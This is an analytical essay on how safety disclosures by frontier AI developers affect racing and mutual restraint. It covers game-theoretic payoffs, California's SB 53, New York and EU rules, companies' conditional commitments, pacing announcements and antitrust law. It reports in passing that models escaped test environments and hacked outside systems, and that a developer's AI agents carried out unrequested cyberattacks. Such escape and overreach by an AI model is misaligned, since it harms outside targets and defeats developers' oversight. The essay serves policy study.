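| The firm's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 10 | 2 |
| Cut corners, with a small prize for being first | 7 | 5 |
| Cut corners, with a large prize for being first | 12 | 5 |

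When the prize is small, a firm does best by matching its rival's level of care. It will take care if it thinks its rival has at least an even chance of doing the same. Two firms that both want to be careful may still cut corners because neither trusts the other, and proof of each other's safeguards could raise their profits from 5 to 10. But proof that a rival has been careless may lead a firm to cut corners when it would otherwise have taken care.

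*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a situation in which the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, and each firm wants to stop developing if and only if its rivals stop. When the firms cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will stop first. Reliable evidence that a rival has stopped is valuable because it removes the reason to keep going.

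When the prize is large, proof that a rival is careful does not give a firm enough reason to be careful too. The firm earns 2 more by cutting corners if the rival is careful and 3 more if the rival is not, so it cuts corners either way. A penalty of more than 3 for cutting corners would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty between 2 and 3 would do so only if the rival was careful, so proof of the rival's safeguards would then help. Disclosure can also make a penalty possible by showing a regulator which firm to fine. Rivals might penalize a careless firm by abandoning their own restraint, but only if they find out soon enough and the firm still has something to lose.

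Sharing safety methods, rather than proof that a firm uses them, has a different drawback. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer to use can increase the overall danger, because countries deploy it sooner. In one of their examples, countries always deploy the most powerful version they can if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent, and hold back if the chance is above about 20 per cent. A new safeguard that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the total risk. One that cut it to nearly zero would reduce the total risk, even though countries would deploy the technology at once.

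It may also be hard to disclose safeguards without disclosing capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams each know only their own capability and enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A rival that saw a team's safety level before choosing its own could double that level to calculate the team's capability.

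## What frontier AI developers must disclose and what a rival can learn from it

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety report on each model they release, but lets them report privately on models they use only inside the company. Rivals can therefore read more about the models they can already test than about those they have never seen. European rules have a similar effect, although they keep more of the documents private.

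### What California makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a safety policy that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, which capabilities trigger extra safeguards, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A developer that makes a material change to its policy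 must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish basic facts about a model when they release it, such as the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe particular tests or require scores.

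Two kinds of report go to the authorities rather than the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain either kind of report under the state's public records law, because the Legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

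An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but does not specify whether those opponents were worried about rivals, hackers or the amount of paperwork. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

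They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it now counts only if someone dies or is injured. If a model breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company without injuring anyone, the developer must report it only if the damage was catastrophic or the model deceived the developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, asked for advice on adding more loss-of-control incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting and mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These recommendations, published on 18 November, are not yet law.

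### What companies may black out

Companies may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. For example, a company could plausibly withhold a prompt that defeats one of its safeguards or the training method behind a new ability.

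Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction in advance. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redacted passage was not a genuine secret. Waymo's permit file raised a similar problem, because nobody appeared in court to argue for releasing it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This makes what developers publish more credible to rivals as well as to the public. Similarly, Danish concrete makers could trust the price figures once the authority collected the invoice prices itself.

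### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers must file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

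A company can probably publish much the same safety policy in both states, so New York's law may give rivals little additional information. But the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rule-making powers, which it could use to require more disclosure.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties on their makers began on 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must show compliance another way.

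Under the Code, a company sends its full safety policy and a full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. It publishes summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

| Information | California | European Union, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Public, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
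| Report on a released model | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Full version to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Serious incidents | State authorities, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | AI Office and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Unreleased models | Summary of internal-use risks to the state, usually every three months | Notice of very large training runs and a forecast of the next risk level, to the AI Office |

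The last row contains the information most valuable to a rival in the race. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. It must also estimate in its safety policy when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones. That estimate would be very useful to a rival, but the company can leave it out of the public summary. SB 53 does not require a forecast.

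The Act separately requires a public summary of the data used to train each model, and an earlier California law has a similar rule. Rivals may learn something about data sources from these summaries, but not much about how a company selected the data or trained on it.

Congress could still replace the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill with its own rules for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by 18 November, when California's governor was still criticising Washington for failing to act.

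### A safety report with a rival's eyes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, with a long safety report called a system card. The company has since released stronger models. SB 53 lets companies publish the required information in a system card, and some of the information in this one is much more useful to a competitor than the rest.

| Kind of content | What the Opus 4.6 card reveals | Use to a rival |
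|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic used protections against helping with weapons of mass destruction and against theft of the model | A standard to match |
| Test methods | The model had outgrown most automated tests of research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff | A warning that its own tests may be too easy |
| Capability level | With experimental supporting software, the model made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, more than double the result with the standard set-up | Evidence that better supporting software can get much more out of a model |
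| Signs of pace | The median member of staff surveyed put the gain in their own productivity at 100 per cent | A rough idea of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |

The disclosures in the first two rows mostly help other companies be careful. A safety team that learns its tests have become too easy can build harder ones before it makes a mistake. Sixteen employees are a weak basis for an important judgement, and outsiders could criticise Anthropic's method only because the company described it.

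A rival could easily check the capability result by buying access to the model and running a similar test. The productivity figure is harder to obtain from outside, but it is less reliable because individual estimates ranged from 30 to 700 per cent and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It probably did not require Anthropic to report the size of the speed-up or the spread of the staff's answers. A company worried about competitors could have reported only that its model stayed below its threshold for automated research, and readers would have had to take that conclusion on trust.

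### If a company published how much research its agents do

Success rates for a company's own AI agents would be a clearer sign of pace than a staff survey. SB 53 does not require companies to publish them, but a company might choose to. Suppose a developer reports that its agents complete, without help, 50 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 25 per cent six months earlier. It also reports that they succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 30 per cent of those that involve writing code to serve models to users.

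Such figures would matter for safety because people may lose track of how a company builds its models if agents do most of the work. A competitor could also learn from them where automation was working well. If the developer added that a typical researcher used $2,000 of AI a day, or $500,000 over 250 working days, a rival that spent a tenth as much might wonder whether it was falling behind.

The figures still would not show how much faster the developer's research was moving. If tasks of this length take up 40 per cent of a researcher's week and agents complete half of them, the agents save at most 20 per cent of the week, and less once someone has checked the results. If such tasks take up only 10 per cent, the saving is at most 5 per cent. A rival would need to know that share and whether researchers had started giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

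A company that publishes voluntarily can choose what to measure and when to release it. Investors and potential recruits like to see fast progress, so voluntary figures may lead rivals to overestimate how fast the company is moving. A mandatory report with a standard definition would be more informative for both regulators and competitors. California may move toward such a requirement, since the November recommendations call for transparency into automated AI research.

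### If a government published a test of hacking ability

Governments can also release capability information themselves. In another invented example, a government institute tests a new model with its safeguards off. The institute reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in every run, at a typical cost of $200, and that the developer's previous model had never succeeded.

The report would reveal an ability that a competitor could not easily discover by buying access if the version customers use refuses many of the tasks that require it. It would also show how much the company's models had improved between generations, and give anyone with a comparable test a target.

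The institute could not easily remove the information that helps rivals without weakening the warning. A competitor could learn from the $200 cost how efficient the model was, but a hospital or bank could also use it to estimate roughly how cheaply someone could attack them if the safeguards failed. If the institute published only that the model had passed a danger threshold, companies that defend networks would have less idea of how urgently they needed to respond.

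| Disclosure | Why it is public | What is hardest for a rival to learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 card | SB 53 required a summary, and Anthropic added detail | Staff's estimates of their own productivity |
| Figures on automated research (example) | The company chooses to publish them | Success rates inside the company and spending on AI |
| Hacking test (example) | A government institute publishes it | What the model can do without safeguards |

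### What rivals know without being told

When a company releases a model, its competitors can start running their own benchmarks, comparing prices and speeds, and looking for weaknesses the same day. They also read the company's research papers and hire its staff, which is easier in California because the state voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing staff must still keep trade secrets, but they leave with a good sense of which approaches worked.

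A rival usually learns little new from a published capability score for a released model. It may learn more from a description of the safeguards, because seeing the model refuse a request doesn't show whether training, a separate filter or a human reviewer was responsible. The rival also cannot see whether the company monitors its own agents. Much of the new information in a safety report about a released model therefore concerns safety, which is an argument for publishing it.

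Unreleased models are different because outsiders cannot test them. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in June. Rivals would normally wait five months to see what it can do. SB 53's public report appears at release, so it does not shorten the wait. The confidential summary might reach the Office of Emergency Services by early April. If the state published it at once, and it described the model's abilities, rivals would learn of them about two months before release.

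In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shorter wait helps firms hold back together, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it could make close rivals take more risks. Neither model can be used to predict with certainty what real companies would do.

The public also has the most to learn about unreleased models. For months before releasing a model, a company might use it to write the code and run the experiments for the next one. If the model escaped or was stolen during that time, it could harm people who had never heard of it.

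A safety policy can also reveal something about unreleased models. If a company suddenly adds a stricter level of protection and says it expects to need it soon, rivals can guess that a more capable system is close. Companies must publish changes to a policy within 30 days, so rivals get this hint fairly soon after the change.

### Telling only the regulator

The simplest way to keep information from competitors is to give it to an authority that keeps it secret. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor.

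Such checks require a regulator with enough skilled staff and a reason to use them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly internal-use summaries may become a formality unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses and shares what it receives. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports, but does not explicitly require it to review the summaries. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had read them.

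The regulator must also be free to act on bad news. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) describes a separate White House process that could influence how companies develop AI, although many of its details remain confidential. If officials and companies agree on weak safeguards in private, researchers and journalists cannot object to them.

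Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to coordinate on safety. A company that wants to keep an expensive safeguard cannot see whether its competitors have kept theirs. It may also repeat a mistake that another company reported months earlier. Rep. Erin Houchin argued in a statement on a federal transparency bill, released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that a model's escape from its test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

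### Publishing later, or without names

Delaying publication would preserve more outside scrutiny. In the example above, the state could publish the April summary in October. Rivals would have had the model for four months by then, so they would learn little about its abilities from the summary. Outsiders could still discover that the company had found a serious danger in the spring and kept using the model anyway, and fear of that embarrassment might make the company more careful. But October would be too late for anyone to object before the release, and a harmful incident could happen in the meantime.

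The right delay also depends on the information. If other companies share a flaw, they should learn of it quickly, or at least as soon as the first company has fixed it. A developer's forecast of when it will make its next major advance could reasonably stay secret until that date has passed.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that aggregates the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out the companies' names. As with cattle prices, aggregation may hide little when there are few firms. If the report covers four incidents and one company had three of them, that company knows the fourth happened at a competitor. News coverage or a former employee might reveal which one.

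Outsiders lose more than rivals do when incidents are reported only as a total for the whole industry. Customers cannot use the total to find the safest supplier, and a careful company gets no credit for a clean record. Campaigners cannot tell whether one developer had all the incidents or each had one. An anonymous account of how each incident happened would be more useful than a count, and could help every developer avoid the same failure. But the more detail it gives, the easier it is to identify the company.

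### Safeguards without scores

A law could instead make companies publish their safeguards in full and keep capability scores private. For example, they would have to disclose whether they monitor their AI agents, who can stop a release, and how often outside experts test the protections. Competitors could copy these practices and check that others were following them, without learning precisely how far ahead anyone was.

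If a company withheld its model's score on weapons knowledge, outsiders would struggle to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. A filter that stops most amateurs from misusing a model may be adequate if the model can provide little information about weapons, but dangerously weak if it can provide a great deal. Publishing a broad risk level instead of a score would give readers some idea of the danger, but would also reveal to rivals when the company had crossed a threshold.

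An independent verifier could see the scores, compare them with the safeguards and publish only a verdict. In September 2026 California adopted a framework for certifying organisations to do this, under SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill calls them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. The state must publish its criteria for choosing them by 1 May 2027. The November recommendations would make independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and release, including for models that customers never see.

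A verdict's reliability depends on the verifier. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient ones may attract more business, and outsiders who cannot see the scores will find the leniency hard to notice. The state could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself or by having a second organisation repeat a sample of their work. It could also publish the scores after a delay so that researchers could check the verdicts.

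## Whether AI developers have matched each other's safeguards or each other's speed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published safety policies with conditional safety commitments, which are promises that depend on what rival developers do. Some of these commitments could lead a company to relax its safeguards, and others could lead it to strengthen them. A company needs reliable information about its rivals to apply either kind.

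### Promises that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

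Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If similar models with few protections are already available, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It also acknowledges that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

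Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose use in research had probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Company | What it learns about rivals | What it has written that it will do | Likely effect on its safeguards |
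|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements | Weaker |
| Google | Similar public models have few protections | May treat the added risk of its own release as low | Weaker |
| Anthropic | None will soon have a highly capable model, but Anthropic will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Stronger |
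| Anthropic | All those with highly capable models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary | Stronger |
| Anthropic | One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Stronger |

One careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic's second commitment applies only if all the relevant rivals are careful. Suppose Anthropic has four such rivals, all careful, and an independent 90 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each. It will then get evidence about all four 66 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent chance for each, the figure falls to 24 per cent. If a company with a clause like OpenAI's has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each of four careful rivals for a careless one, it will make at least one such mistake 19 per cent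 of the time. Poor information therefore makes safeguards less likely to rise under a commitment like Anthropic's and more likely to fall under a clause like OpenAI's.

Accurate information can also weaken safeguards if it shows that a rival has weakened its own. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and one drops a filter that stops people from getting help with cyberattacks. The other can correctly reason that dropping its own filter would add little risk, because attackers can already use the first model. Once both filters are gone, restoring only one would do little good. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect, but a company can keep that promise while weakening its safeguards as its rival does.

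California's law provides more of the information OpenAI and Google need to apply their clauses than of the information Anthropic needs to apply its commitments. OpenAI's and Google's clauses concern released models, on which large developers must publish a safety report. Anthropic's first two commitments also depend on rivals' unreleased models, and the state keeps its reports on those confidential. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a commitment applies. If it learned that a rival was catching up, the first commitment would no longer require it to delay.

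### From an unconditional promise to a conditional one

Anthropic's original 2023 policy did not depend on rivals in this way. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

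Anthropic weakened a safety promise and gave its rivals' speed as the reason, but it was responding partly to something it expected. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, had not yet arisen. The change also does not show that safety disclosures were to blame, since anyone could see without them that rivals were releasing better models.

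In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were ways to verify it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Anthropic thought pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. A useful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country, each able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. Felstead's main concern is that competition law might prevent such an agreement.

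In 2023, an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none did because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. If other developers agreed with him, proof that their rivals had stopped would not have persuaded them to stop too.

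### How similar the safety policies have become

Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

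Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and notes that California and New York then put the idea into law. If so, the companies copied a safeguard they had read about, but before any law required them to publish such policies. They also had other reasons to write them. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing this kind of policy, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one.

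The safety policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are more alike in structure than in what they require, so a company could copy the structure of a rival's policy without giving the public the same protection. All three set thresholds for dangerous abilities and cover biological weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the lower of its two thresholds, and also during development for one that reaches the higher. Google's protections against misuse of a model's answers apply only to outside release, though its rules for models that automate research also cover high-risk internal use. Anthropic no longer lists specific protections for future models and instead describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

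More recent similarities have a clearer legal cause. OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and serve as its public summary under the European Code of Practice. In 2025 OpenAI had moved the risk of AI being used to persuade people out of its Preparedness Framework. The second policy includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four main risks, although OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory. The European Code requires companies to assess the same four risks, so OpenAI probably added manipulation because of the Code rather than because Google's policy also covers it.

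The Code could also lead companies to match each other's published safeguards. It commits them to a "state-of-the-art" safety policy, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If one company published a better way to monitor its AI agents, the others might have to match it. The European AI Office could apply what it learns from companies' confidential reports, so the standard might rise even when rivals cannot read the details.

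### What the companies learned from each other in private

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. The tests depended on private contact between the companies, because each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other, which no outsider could have arranged by buying access. Publishing the results let other developers and researchers use the findings. The companies tested models they had already released, so they revealed little about how fast either was developing new ones.

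Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses in their models, and the Forum publishes some technical reports. Google cites these reports in its safety policy, and OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it uses when assessing risks. Companies should share some information privately, such as a warning that people are using a new trick to defeat safeguards, because publishing it would help attackers.

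On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the other two companies did not immediately comment. Lehane compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines. His account does not show what the companies told each other or whether any of them changed a safeguard as a result, but it suggests that they wanted something from each other that published safety reports did not provide.

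### A promise matched within a day

Three days before Lehane's announcement, Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would match the commitment.

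Here one developer publicly announced a safeguard, and a rival almost immediately promised to match it. But no law had required the announcement, and such a promise commits a developer to little until the evaluators start work. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. OpenAI had a separate reason to accept closer supervision, because a group of its AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

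That incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave for wanting to slow down. He urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them, and mentioned similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster across the industry since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Models of AI races suggest that such news might make a company speed up, but Amodei used it to argue that everyone should slow down.

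Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader may want a slowdown because it is worried about safety or because it wants to keep its lead, and readers cannot tell from an essay which reason matters more. Altman's support is also hard to interpret, since a company that is behind gains if the leader slows down.

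Amodei also describes safeguards spreading less publicly, through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account favors his own company and he gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, since companies may compete on safety to attract scarce researchers even if most customers want the most capable model.

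By the end of September the White House had also arranged a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia at the White House meeting. The accord gave the companies a common standard, so they did not have to work one out from each other's disclosures. But if audit results stay private, companies cannot use them to check whether their rivals have kept their promises.

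### Claude Mythos Preview

The release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for testing whether safety disclosures make rivals speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a large improvement in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So for about two months, most rivals could read about Mythos Preview without being able to buy access to a model like it.

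Rivals learned from Anthropic's April account that such a jump was possible, which could have made them more willing to spend money on similar training. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. A rival planning its next model might have reacted to the finding about exploiting flaws, while a company deciding how urgently to search its own software would have cared more about the one on finding them.

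The earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's ability about seven months later, around November 2026, even if nobody had learned anything from Anthropic, so a rival model that matched it then would not be evidence of a faster race. A model released within a few weeks of April must already have been in development, so the disclosure could have changed its release date or who was allowed to use it, but hardly what it could do.

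A release between those dates would be more suggestive but still ambiguous. From June, rivals could test Fable 5 directly, and they could also have learned from former Anthropic staff or from leaks. Only internal records could show that the April account itself made a company speed up. An example would be a record of a decision in May to move researchers or computing power to work on hacking ability because of that account.

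Rivals could also have copied the restricted release. A company that gave its next model to selected defenders before selling it widely would be matching a safeguard, even if Anthropic's news had led it to build the model faster. Anthropic used the release to argue for regulation. In June, Amodei wrote that biological risks and serious risks from autonomous AI might soon follow Mythos, and called for faster government action, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

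### Announcing a delay also reveals a schedule

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two small steps towards slowing down. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to improve later models. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

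The second announcement tells rivals roughly when Anthropic will begin training its next model, which companies normally keep secret. A cautious competitor now has some assurance that it can take six extra weeks without falling further behind, but one that wants to overtake Anthropic has learned that it has six extra weeks to do so. Anthropic could hardly have persuaded anyone that it was slowing down without giving some idea of its schedule, so its safety disclosure also gave rivals competitive information.

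Critics doubt that Anthropic's first step, a 14-day wait after each generation of models, will slow anyone much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations before AI reaches a critical level of ability, which he calls optimistic. The waits would then add at most 12 weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all developers, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is much closer to the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. The difference between the two waiting periods is consistent with a conditional commitment, in which Anthropic takes a small step alone and a larger one if its rivals have to take it too.

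Other developers can observe the training delay only indirectly, as a later release, and Anthropic might have needed the extra time anyway to obtain chips or fix a fault. The embedded evaluators could publicly confirm that Anthropic had kept its promise. Without that confirmation, a rival that would slow down if Anthropic did has to decide whether to believe the company.

### Separating the law's effect

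None of these episodes isolates the effect of a legal duty to disclose. The companies chose to publish their first safety policies, and Altman was responding to an essay published voluntarily. The cross-tests and the September talks depended on private contact. OpenAI's second policy does respond to the law, but the company was following a regulator's list, not reacting to what a rival had to reveal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers are using the public announcements as evidence.

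A before-and-after comparison would not be convincing, because California's law took effect for every large developer at the same time, in a year when AI was advancing unusually fast. Smaller developers are mostly exempt, but they differ too much from the large ones to make a good comparison. A better approach might be to follow the German fuel study, which compared petrol and diesel sold at the same stations.

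Researchers could make a similar comparison within AI companies, because the law requires them to publish risk summaries for released models but not for internal use. If disclosure helps companies match each other's safeguards, new safeguards should have spread faster for released models than for internal use since January 2026. To test whether disclosure also gives rivals information that speeds up the race, researchers could check whether companies brought releases forward after a rival's report revealed an unexpected ability, but not after an equally strong model appeared with a vague report. Both tests would need dated records of what companies did internally, which embedded evaluators could collect more easily than outsiders.

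## Competition law and the 2026 dispute over AI safety talks

In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked the US government to let AI developers discuss safety with each other. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. The case raises the old problem in competition law of distinguishing an agreement between rivals from rivals merely watching and copying each other.

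### Agreement and imitation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Tacit coordination involves no agreement, so it does not break this law, even if it raises prices as much as a cartel would. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest on parallel conduct alone and must include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

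An agreement does not have to be written down or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema company sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price for their films. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, but they largely did as the letter asked. Each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed all of them. The Supreme Court held that accepting an invitation to join such a plan was enough to form a conspiracy.

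If there is an agreement, a court has to decide how closely to examine it. Some kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning regardless of the reason for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead points out that courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. A joint decision to delay new AI models could fall into that category.

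### Exchanging information without fixing a price

*United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) concerned makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States who, on request, told each other the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The 18 firms made about 90 per cent of the region's sales. They had not agreed on prices, prices had been drifting down and new firms were entering the market. The Supreme Court still found the exchange illegal, because the boxes were much alike, a few sellers dominated and a firm that learned a rival's price usually matched it. The exchange also let sellers check whether a buyer had invented a cheaper offer, which solved a problem Stigler had described five years earlier.

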